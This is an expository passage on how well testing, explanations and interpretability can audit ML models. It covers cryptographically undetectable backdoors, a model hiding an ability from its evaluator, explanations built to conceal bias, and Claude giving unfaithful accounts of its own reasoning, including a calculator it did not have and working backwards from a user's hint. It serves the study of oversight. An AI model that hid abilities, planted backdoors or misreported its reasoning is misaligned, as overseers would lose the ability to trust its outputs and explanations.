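
### Backdoors that nobody can feasibly detect

Even full access to a model is sometimes provably insufficient. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that hires an outside firm to train its loan classifier. The model does well on the bank's test files, but the firm has given it a backdoor, a hidden way to change its decisions. The firm can then sell applicants a small change to their applications, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, that guarantees approval.

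Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a dishonest firm can plant such a backdoor in any classifier without black-box testing being able to reveal it. Without the firm's secret key, a tester cannot feasibly find even one input on which the altered model and the original disagree. Watching other customers use the backdoor would not help the bank make new altered applications.

For certain training methods, they also prove that even an auditor with the weights and the training data cannot feasibly tell whether the model has a backdoor. The firm runs the prescribed training method on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers the method uses. Like Srivastava's cryptographic theorem, these results rest on standard but unproven assumptions. The proofs for auditors with full access cover only quite simple models, including networks with a single hidden layer, so it is unclear whether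 anyone could hide a backdoor this way in a large language model.

The bank can protect itself to some extent without finding the backdoor:

- It can supply the random numbers itself and require a proof that the firm ran the training correctly. This takes considerably more computation, and it suits a firm that only rents out computers better than one that also provides expertise.
- It can add random noise to each application before the model sees it, which may drown out a small alteration. But the bank has to know roughly how large the alterations are, and a firm that expects the noise can plan for it.
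- It can train the model a little further and hope to disrupt the backdoor, although Goldwasser and colleagues show that some backdoors survive this.

An alternative to testing is to prove mathematically that a model has a desired property. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a 2017 result that verifying even simple properties of a common kind of neural network is NP-complete. Verification therefore faces the same worst-case barrier as the search for circuits. Proofs are still possible for restricted systems or particular properties, and Hadad and colleagues obtained some for image models.

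### Showing that an ability is absent

Developers sometimes want to argue that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability, but more tests may not settle the question. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) asks which inputs a model can tell apart and which its evaluator can.

In Mahran's worked example, each input is a solution to a problem, with valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9. The evaluator reads only the answer. The test is to send the model a solution and accept any solution with the same answer as a reply, since the two look the same to the evaluator.

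A model that cannot tell an 8 from a 3 has to treat both alike, so it fails on at least one of them unless it picks replies at random. In that case, its chance of passing both is at most 1/4, and if the evaluator tries each five times, its chance of passing all ten is below one in 1,000. A model that can read the reasoning as well as the answer can reply exactly as if it read only the answer, and the evaluator cannot distinguish it from one that really can read only the answer. Passing the test shows that the model can tell apart everything the evaluator can, but it doesn't show what else the model can tell apart.

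Asking more or harder questions does not help if the evaluator reads only the answers. If the evaluator also reads the reasoning, a cooperative model can demonstrate its ability. But a model that still hides its ability fails in exactly the same places as an honest, weaker model, so a detector that treated these failures as signs of concealment would flag the honest model too.

Some of this is close to true by definition, since no test of replies can distinguish two systems that always reply identically. Mahran himself begins by saying it is well known that tests can set only a lower bound on capability. The proofs show that a model could in principle imitate a weaker one, but not that a given model could work out how the weaker one would behave, or that it would try. The theorem also does not cover auditors who are allowed to alter the model, by training it further or adding noise to its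 weights, because they are no longer testing the same model. But anyone who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability has to assume that the model is not hiding it.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

A test score can mislead even when there is no trigger, sabotage or concealment. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training population. The random seed, an arbitrary number that fixes the random choices made in training, may determine which model the developer gets.

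They illustrate this with a standard model of epidemics. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the number of people each patient infects per day and $D$ is the number of days a patient stays infectious. A disease with $\beta = 1.2$ and $D = 1$ grows at 0.2 per day, and so does one with $\beta = 0.25$ and $D = 20$. No amount of early data on infections can distinguish them. In a city of a million people, though, the model predicts about 15,000 simultaneous infections at the peak for the first and about 478,000 for the second.

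The same thing happens with real data. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models that predict pressure inside the eye from genetic variants. Many variants form clusters that are nearly always inherited together, so each model used a different variant to represent each cluster. All 1,000 performed about equally well on a mainly British test group, but their performance varied far more on people from other backgrounds. A model's rank in one group correlated only weakly with its rank in the other (0.135). They also showed mathematically that, for a simplified type of neural network, a small shift in the inputs aimed at one network can triple its error while barely affecting another network with the same test score.

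The paper also reports underspecification in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. These experiments date from 2020, and scale may reduce the problem for language models. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) trained models that differed only in their seeds and measured how far their next-word predictions diverged. The predictions grew more similar early in training and then diverged, converging again later only in the larger models. Agreement was less reliable on rare words than on common ones, which is a problem for auditors because ordinary test sets contain few rare cases.

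An audit of one model may therefore not carry over to its replacement. If our lender retrains its network with the same method and data and gets the same test score, the new network may still treat unusual applicants differently.

### What tests can establish

A single failure proves that a model can fail, and testers can search for one instead of sampling at random. D'Amour and colleagues recommend "stress tests" aimed at behaviour that matters in use. The lender could compare error rates between groups of applicants, try the model on files from another region, or check whether changing an irrelevant detail changes the decision. In the worst-case proofs, triggers are scattered at random or hidden using a secret key. Ordinary faults are likely to be easier to find, since a car that misjudges one snowy road will probably misjudge others.

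Testing can also put a useful upper limit on how often a model fails. If a model passes 3,000 representative tests, we can be 95% confident that it fails less than about once in 1,000 uses. That assurance would be enough for a program that suggests film titles, but far from enough for an autopilot.

Comparing two models is often easier than measuring either one. Suppose two models are given the same 10,000 tests, and one fails 50 while the other fails 100. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 25, so the first model is almost certainly better on cases like these. It is less certain to be better in use. Image models largely kept their ranking on the rebuilt ImageNet, but the ranking of the 1,000 genetic models barely carried over to a new population. The genetic models' original scores were almost equal, so a clear lead is probably more likely than a narrow one to hold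 when the population changes.

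## Experiments: do explanations reveal faults, to programs and to people?

The impossibility theorem concerns the worst-case model, so it doesn't establish how well explanations work on the networks people train in practice. Researchers can test this by building a fault into a model and checking whether the explanations expose it. In some experiments a program compares the explanations numerically, and in others people receive the explanations and have to make a decision.

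### Maps that survive scrambling

Many explanations of image models are saliency maps, which highlight the pixels on which a decision supposedly rested. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on the model at all. They replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and redrew the map at each step. If a map still looked the same once all the learned weights were gone, it could not have been explaining what the network had learned.

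Randomising layers greatly changed the maps drawn from the plain gradient and from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer of the network. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative contributions while working back through the network, gave practically the same map however many layers were random. The researchers also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. For one of these networks, guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the answer. An edge detector, which uses no trained model, produced images strikingly similar to some of the maps.

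Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. After several blocks of layers had been randomized, a viewer could still make out the photographed bird in the explanation, but the positive and negative signs were unrelated to the original ones. The bird remained visible partly because the method multiplies a slope by the pixel's distance from a baseline. With a black baseline, every black pixel gets zero under any model, so the outline of the picture survives.

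Later work has made these checks look less decisive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) put two objects in each image and trained networks to label only one of them. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object the network was trained to label, and passed. Its earlier failure may therefore be partly due to the images, since a photograph of a single bird contains little to highlight except the bird. Researchers still use the check, but *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), for example, uses it to supplement other measures because of its known shortcomings.

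A method that passes on one kind of network won't necessarily pass on another, either. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) ran randomisation checks, scrambling either the weights or the image, on newer models that include vision transformers. Most methods showed little sensitivity to the scrambling, and Grad-CAM, which had done well in 2018, showed almost none on two of the transformers. Evidence is also missing for the best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, whose entries are blank in Sarpong and Commey's table of published results from these checks.

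Faithfulness has proved difficult to measure directly. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compared eleven attribution methods on eight image models. The methods differed clearly in how compact and stable their maps were and how well they located the relevant object, but they did not differ significantly on a measure of faithfulness (p = 0.57). These results could help someone choose a method with compact, stable maps, but they don't show which method is most faithful.

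### A cue nobody suspects

LIME revealed that a text classifier relied on the word "Posting", which suggested that attributions are most useful when nobody knows what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested that use in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks to sort X-rays of hands by bone age, after pasting a hospital tag onto only those in the pre-puberty group, so that a network could identify the group from the tag. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to a clean image moved it into the associated group more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time. They repeated the experiment with a striped pattern and a blurred background as cues, and with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

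When the researchers gave faulty models tagged images, the attribution maps highlighted the tag. Their similarity to an ideal map that marks only the tag ranged from 0.47 to 0.88 across four methods and three tasks. (Identical pictures score 1, and two unrelated photographs score below 0.005.) But the sound models' maps of the same images scored from 0.41 to 0.81, even though these models hardly used the tag. A highlighted tag is therefore poor evidence that a model relies on the tag. All the methods performed poorly on the blurred background.

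Adding the tag and seeing whether the decision changes is a much better test, and it is how the researchers sorted the models originally. But an auditor has to think of the tag before trying it.

The same team asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one group that the model might rely on irrelevant cues and told the other group nothing. The median ratings were:

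| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, no group rejected the faulty model. People who saw attribution maps or concept scores rated it 3 and the sound model 4, while people without explanations rated both 4. The explanations therefore helped slightly, but a rating of 3 would probably not stop a release. The only group to reject the faulty model had both the warning and the concept scores, and the method can score a concept only after someone has named it.

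This study covered only images, where an irrelevant cue may be hard to put into words. An explanation that lists words may reveal more. The result for images is also disputed. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to measure whether explanations reveal an unsuspected cue, and concludes that some may.

### Innocent explanations and conflicting ones

A developer may also want the explanation to mislead. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that decided purely by race or gender, yet the LIME and SHAP explanations showed neither as important. The data concerned criminal defendants, crime in local communities and applicants for credit. The researchers set out to deceive, so their result doesn't show that honestly trained models hide bias in this way, but it matters to a regulator who relies on such explanations to investigate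 a company with something to hide. Popoola and Sheppard regard this kind of deception as a structural risk of all post-hoc explanation.

Even when nobody is trying to deceive, two methods may explain the same decision differently. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Almost always, 22 of them ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. They minded when the methods named different inputs as most important, ranked inputs differently, or differed on whether an input counted for or against a decision. One data scientist had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. Hardly any minded differences in the numbers alone, because LIME and SHAP report different quantities.

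Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into measures. The simplest is the share of inputs that two explanations have in common among their top $k$:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{|\text{top}_k(E_a) \cap \text{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}.$$

Suppose one method ranks missed payments, credit in use and recent applications as the top three reasons for our lender's refusal, while another ranks missed payments, years in the job and credit in use. The lists share two of three inputs, so their agreement is 2/3. A stricter measure counts only inputs with the same rank in both lists. Only missed payments qualifies, so the score is 1/3. The researchers compared six methods on four real datasets and found that they often disagreed, across many kinds of models.

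They then showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would trust. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. The group was small, but the theory suggests that their difficulty was real. SHAP and LIME could disagree about the two loan rules even when both were calculated correctly, because they measure different things. A data scientist who hasn't decided what they want to measure has no good way of choosing between the results.

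*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, with a setting that controls how much. This would reduce confusion for data scientists. But methods can agree and still be wrong, and agreement is weaker evidence that the explanations are right once a developer has trained for it.

### When people can see the whole model

Readable models ought to avoid most of these problems, because the reader sees the actual rule. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested how people use such models, in four experiments with 3,800 participants recruited online. The participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that computed a weighted sum of either two inputs or eight. Some saw the weights as well as the prediction, and others saw only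 the prediction. The two-input and eight-input versions made the same predictions for nearly all the apartments, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

People who saw the weights of the two-input model were best at guessing what it would predict, but they did not use it better. On ordinary apartments, participants would have been more accurate on average if they had copied the model. Yet those who could see the simple model strayed from its predictions about as far as those who had the eight-input model as a black box strayed from that model's predictions.

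The more surprising result came from an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, however few bedrooms there were, so its prediction was much too high. Participants who saw the model's weights could have spotted the problem, but they corrected the prediction less than those who didn't see them. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, found the same effect.

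The researchers suspected that the display gave people too much to look at. In the fourth experiment they added a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and the difference between the groups essentially disappeared. In the third, participants made their own estimate before seeing the model, and those who could see the weights then corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. Asking a loan officer for a judgement before showing the score might therefore help more than displaying the weights beside it. However, the participants were members of the public guessing prices for a few dollars, and a loan officer has more practice and more at stake.

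### Clinicians and a biased model

Professionals can be misled too. A 2023 trial in the medical journal *JAMA*, led by Sarah Jabbour at the University of Michigan, asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases with test results and a chest X-ray. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the researchers deliberately trained some of the models to be biased. One gave a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray behind the prediction. For the biased models, this could highlight something irrelevant, such as low bone density.

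| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered about two of the eleven lost points, which could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the trial rules out a full recovery but not a useful partial one. The trial also tested only one kind of explanation. With a heatmap over the bones, the clinician has to work out that the model is responding to age, and a plain statement that age drove the prediction might have been easier to act on.

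*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations that were closer to the model's own procedure. The model estimated how far along a pregnancy was by comparing parts of an ultrasound image with parts of its training images, and it could display the matches. Ten clinicians dated the pregnancies in 65 images without help, then with the model's estimate, then with the matches as well. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimate. It fell to 14.3 days with the matches, but this further drop could easily be due to chance in so small a group. The model's own average error was 9.4 days.

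Despite the small average gain, some clinicians did worse with the matches than without them. Those who said afterwards that the explanations had helped were mostly the ones who had improved. Nothing the researchers knew about the participants beforehand, including age and experience, predicted who would benefit. On average, clinicians became slightly more confident in their estimates when they saw the matches, although their accuracy did not clearly improve. Because the explanations always came last, some of the gain may be due to practice.

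### How much explanations add

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis of 27 articles on explainable AI (XAI), provides the best overall estimate. AI advice with an explanation improved people's accuracy by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help, enough to move an average participant to about the 70th percentile of the unaided group. Most of that gain came from the advice, since adding an explanation to the same kind of advice improved accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move an average participant to about the 54th percentile of the group given advice alone.

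Even this estimate may be too high. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, the gain was 0.05 and could have been chance, while in those with the highest risk it was 0.28. Without the high-risk studies, the overall gain fell to 0.07 (confidence interval −0.01 to 0.15). Attributions, similar examples and counterfactuals ("you would have got the loan with one fewer missed payment") did not differ reliably from one another.

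Medical imaging shows much the same pattern. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews the field and rates only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time unaided, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a saliency map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant.

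Explanations can help on some tasks even when their average effect is near zero. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two experiments to measure how much the explanations could have added to what people already knew. In one, people had to spot deceptive writing, a task where they may miss clues that a model detects, and all three kinds of explanation improved their decisions. In the other, they had to judge whether a text was positive or negative. The explanations contained little that readers could not see for themselves, and performance barely changed. The paper suggests testing people without explanations first and then choosing explanations that fill the gaps. This seems sensible. Researchers usually choose an explanation method before they know what their participants lack, which may account for some of the disappointing results.

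Fluent explanations from a language model do not obviously solve the problem. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) counted how many participants were more accurate than the AI advising them. With the prediction alone, 24 of 80 were. The proportion was similar when a neutral explanation came with the prediction, and lower when the explanation was written to persuade. This comparison was exploratory and needs repeating, but a persuasive explanation clearly could lead people to accept a wrong answer.

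### Conditions the experiments leave out

Most of these experiments are short, and participants seldom find out whether they were right. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined 74 studies of people working with AI. Only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct outcome, three of those tracked how their use of the AI changed from one trial to the next, and none compared people who got feedback with people who didn't. A radiologist who uses the same system for a year might learn which heatmaps to distrust, but these studies can't establish whether this happens. Haag's meta-analysis also excluded experiments that gave explanations after each task to help people learn.

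The choice of cases also matters. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but the participants saw only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. In such a test, any explanation that makes people agree with the AI more often will appear to help, even if it would also persuade them to accept bad advice. The Michigan trial avoided this problem by including wrong advice, but a biased model supplied the advice in half of the AI-assisted cases, and we do not know how clinicians would react to one bad prediction among hundreds of good ones.

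Haag's figures also cover only accuracy in choosing between fixed options. Explanations might be useful in other ways, such as helping a refused applicant find an error in the file or helping a developer debug a model over several weeks. Asking someone to make a dozen quick judgements with an explanation on the screen doesn't test these uses.

### The case for readable models

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that lenders, courts and hospitals should stop explaining black boxes and use readable models for high-stakes decisions. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, summarises her objections: post-hoc explanations are unstable and often unfaithful to the model, and they give no formal guarantee of accountability.

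The argument is very strong for our lender. Suppose the lender explains its neural network with the five-term score. If the score matched the network on every possible applicant, the lender could replace the network with the score. If it doesn't match, some applicants will receive a wrong explanation, and nobody will know which ones. Either way, applicants gain nothing from the lender keeping the network. If the lender used the score itself, a refused applicant could dispute the actual rule behind the decision rather than an approximation of it.

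When data comes as a table of meaningful inputs, the network often predicts no better than a simple model, although better prediction is the usual argument for using it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite several studies in which simple models were as accurate as complex ones. The 1,000 genetic models that scored about equally well give a further reason to expect this, because when so many different models fit the data, there is a fair chance that one of them is readable. A lender that has never looked for a readable model can't claim to need the network for its accuracy. The lender should have to show how many more loans it would get right with the network and why that gain justifies giving up a rule people can check.

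The apartment experiments fit this argument least well, because people who were shown a fully readable model still missed its mistake. However, they were making quick estimates one after another. An auditor with a week to study the same model would very likely question a rule that adds $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. Readability helps people find faults only if somebody has the time and the job of looking for them. The experiments are also evidence against making readable models too big, since participants had considerably more trouble predicting the visible model with eight inputs than the one with two.

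A more serious objection is that many systems now do things no readable model can do. No readable model comes close to a large language model on open-ended work such as summarising an unfamiliar contract, answering follow-up questions about it and drafting a reply. Leonelli accepts Rudin's criticism of explanations but argues that "one cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree", and thinks Rudin's remedy belongs to a time when developers could still choose a readable model.

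This is right about the contract but has little bearing on the loan, because a lender that starts using a language model to approve applications could still use a five-term score instead. Much of the choice Leonelli regards as closed is still open wherever the final decision depends on a few facts that someone can write down.

Leonelli's own proposal makes use of this. In a claim for welfare benefits, a language model would read the documents and extract facts such as income, residency and employment status. A Bayesian network, a diagram of explicit probabilities connecting those facts, would work out whether the person qualifies, and would send the language model back to the documents if the facts were inconsistent. The claimant could challenge a fact or a link in the diagram. The language model would remain opaque, and if it misread a payslip, the network's calculation would be valid but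 based on the wrong income. But the claimant knows what they earn and could correct the figure without understanding the language model. So far this is only a design, and Leonelli lists the translation from ordinary language into the network's fixed categories among its unsolved problems.

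## Laboratory studies: what is found inside models, and whether their written reasoning matches it

In Leonelli's design for welfare claims, a person can check every step except the language model's reading of the documents. Researchers who want to check that step can look for evidence in the model's internal activity or in its chain of thought, the reasoning text that many language models write before an answer. In a few experiments, researchers compared the two and found that the text did not always match the activity.

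### Why a neuron rarely means one thing

Most neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to understand the model by labeling each neuron with what activates it. Researchers attribute this partly to *superposition*, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across several neurons.

Suppose two neurons in our lender's network have to carry three facts about an applicant. Training might settle on these patterns of activity:

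| Fact | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 1 | 0 |
| New job | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Recent credit application | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To test for a fact, a later layer multiplies each neuron's activity by the number in that fact's row and adds the results. If the applicant has only missed a payment, the activity is (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Counting negative readings as zero gives exactly the right answer. If the applicant has also changed jobs, the two patterns add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The right two facts still have positive readings, but at half strength. If all three facts are true, the patterns cancel out to (0, 0), the same activity as for an applicant with a clean record.

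The arrangement therefore works well as long as the facts seldom occur together. This holds for most concepts in text, because a sentence involves very few of the concepts a language model represents. But anyone who looks only at neuron 1 will find that it responds to all three facts.

### Splitting activity into features

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, simpler network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It takes the model's activity at some point, a list of numbers $x$, and converts it into a much longer list of "features" $a$, nearly all of them zero. It then has to rebuild the original list from the features:

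$$a = \max(0,\; W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a.$$

In the basic version, training adjusts the weights $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ and the offsets $b$ to minimise

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i a_i .$$

The first term penalises mistakes in the rebuilt list. The second penalises using many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. For the lender's two neurons, a good solution would have three features, one for each fact. Researchers don't specify the features in advance. They label each one afterwards by reading the texts that activate it, so a label is a human judgement and may be too coarse.

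In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a related network called a cross-layer transcoder. It predicts what the model's layers of neurons would output, so researchers can replace the neurons with its features to form what they call a *replacement model*. The largest one they built for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, had 30 million features. Only about a hundred features are active on any one word or word fragment.

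### Tracing a decision

An *attribution graph* is a diagram of the features that were active on one prompt and of how strongly each influenced the others. The link from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the strength

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of the first feature and $w_{s\to t}$ is the weight connecting them on this prompt. The researchers freeze the model's other nonlinear steps at the values they had on the prompt, so the links into a feature simply add up to the input that feature receives. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. Software therefore keeps only the parts that most affect the output, which typically removes nine-tenths of the features and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour.

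Since the graph describes the replacement model, it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, researchers return to the original model, suppress or boost a group of features, and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this with a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which Claude completed with "Austin". The graph showed one path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento".

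The researchers changed an intermediate step and correctly predicted which new answer the model would give. This is much better evidence than a saliency map, which may highlight a hospital tag even when the model hardly uses it.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The best-known example is a sum. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, its features form two main paths that run side by side:

- One path works with rough sizes. It combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" and arrives at a total of about 92.
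- The other path works with last digits. One of its features responds when a number ending in 6 meets a number ending in 9, and it activates features for a total ending in 5.

The paths then combine. If "about 92" means anything from 88 to 97, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5. The rough path can be off by three without changing the answer.

Ameisen and colleagues checked this by suppressing the features for "ends in 6". Claude then confidently answered 98, which was still roughly the right size but had the last digit that 9 + 9 would give. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Claude answered 91. The researchers therefore warn against reading too much into the exact digits. Their evidence that the two paths are largely separate is stronger than any simple account of what happens within each.

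Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude for the sum in one word and then asked how it had got the answer. Claude described the schoolbook method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. But when the researchers traced the answer in this longer conversation, they found the same features as before. They suggest that the model learns to add and learns to explain addition in different ways. It learns explanations by imitating those in its training text, but its method of adding is whatever the adjustment of its weights produced, so the two need not match.

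Claude's account correctly shows that the answer is 95, but it does not accurately describe how Claude reached that answer. Although this hardly matters for a sum, a loan officer who asks a language model why it recommended a refusal may also get an explanation that justifies the recommendation without accurately describing how the model reached it.

### What tracing misses

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are drawn from these successes, and even in these the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model did.

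Some of the failures come from *attention*, the mechanism by which a language model moves information from earlier words to the current one. The graphs take the pattern of attention as given and do not explain it. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. Claude answered B, and the graph showed that this answer came from a feature that was active just after option B. An auditor would want to know how Claude identified 1945 as the right year, but the graph did not show this.

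The replacement model also makes mistakes. The researchers put the difference between it and the original into "error nodes", which influence other features but nobody can interpret. In one test, a prompt with scrambled spelling asked for password-stealing software, and Claude refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to its source.

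A graph also shows only active features, but an inactive feature may be the reason for an answer. Claude has "can't answer" features that are on by default and are switched off by familiar names. If a name is familiar but Claude has little other information about the person, it may invent an answer. To explain the invented answer, researchers have to notice that the "can't answer" features are missing from the graph.

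Even when the replacement model gives the right output, it may compute it differently from the original, as our lender's five-term score did. For an 18-layer research model, the replacement's most likely next word matched the original's on 50% of test prompts, after the researchers had excluded the easiest predictions. With the error nodes added, the two match exactly on the prompt under study, but only because the correction forces them to. When Ameisen and colleagues disturbed both models in the same way, the effects were similar one layer later but became less alike over further layers.

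Lindsey and colleagues say that if their method found nothing wrong with a model, they would count that as only very modest evidence against the model being dangerous, because there is a good chance they would have missed any problem.

### Simpler detectors

An auditor who already knows what to look for may be able to use a *linear probe* instead of features. A probe is a weighted sum of a model's internal activity, which researchers fit to labelled examples. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, which compared probes with sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful requests. The probes were almost perfect, even on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. A detector that used one autoencoder feature could not fit its training examples. Detectors with about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly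 worse on unfamiliar ones.

The team also fitted probes to the autoencoder's rebuilt version of the activity. These did worse on unfamiliar prompts than probes fitted to the original, apparently because the autoencoder had discarded some of the information that mattered. This seriously weakens the case for treating a list of features as a full inventory of what a model represents.

However, the comparison used a task that suits probes. Someone has to supply labelled examples of harmful requests, so a probe can't be used to find a concept that nobody has thought of. Sparse autoencoders, like LIME, might still be useful for finding such concepts. Blind trials, in which auditors search for a planted fault, test this more directly.

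The field has since moved towards narrower goals. In December 2025, the same Google DeepMind team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems and measuring progress on them. Anthropic kept developing the older tools. Its *Circuits Updates* (2026) still describes sparse autoencoders as valuable, but the company has also acknowledged that their output is hard to read. Its *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a method that turns internal activity directly into text. This should be easier to use, but a fluent description could still be wrong, as Claude's account of its addition was, so it would need the same checks by intervention.

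Barez, Wu and colleagues reviewed the field in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) and asked whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They think it is unclear whether current methods are suitable or sufficient for the crucial failures that behavioural tests handle badly. They discuss the risk of false confidence from a partial or incorrect understanding. They also note that retraining a sparse autoencoder with a different random seed can produce different features. This should worry auditors, because if two of them can get different lists of concepts from the same model, at least some of the features depend on the tool.

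In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team, whose main aim had been a full account of how neural networks work, also announced a shift. It now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring a model's internal activity and investigating why a model misbehaved (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Lindsey attributes the change to urgent need and does not say that the old programme failed, so the change is weak evidence about whether full understanding is possible. It does suggest that nobody should plan a release around having that understanding soon.

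### Reasoning written before the answer

Claude explained its addition after it had answered, so the explanation could not have affected the answer. A chain of thought is written before the answer, and each word becomes part of the input for the next. The model can therefore use the text in its computation, like notes on scrap paper, but it may not actually rely on it.

In one of three examples that Lindsey and colleagues traced, Claude needed the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed it working from the square root of 64, as it had written. In another, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. Claude wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none, and the graph showed no sign of any calculation. The researchers think it was probably guessing.

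The third example is the most worrying. Claude again had to find the cosine and multiply it by 5, but this time the user claimed to have worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The graph showed Claude dividing 4 by 5 and writing down 0.8 as the cosine. (The true value, with the angle in radians, is about 0.755.) Claude's written steps nevertheless presented the answer as if it had been calculated from the cosine. Suppressing the features for "4" or "divide by 5" moved Claude's response away from 0.8, as expected from the graph.

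An auditor could have caught this backwards reasoning without looking inside the model. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, Claude's working changed to reach the new one, whereas in the square-root problem Claude got the right answer whatever the user suggested. The graph shows how the backwards reasoning worked, but not why Claude attended to the hint, because that happened in the model's attention mechanism. The researchers chose these prompts with a clear guess about what they would find, so the examples show that unfaithful reasoning occurs, but not how often.

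### Hints that models use but do not mention

Experiments with hints can estimate how often a model's chain of thought omits something that influenced its answer. The researcher asks the model the same multiple-choice question twice, first without a hint and then with one that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint very probably caused the change, and the researcher checks whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

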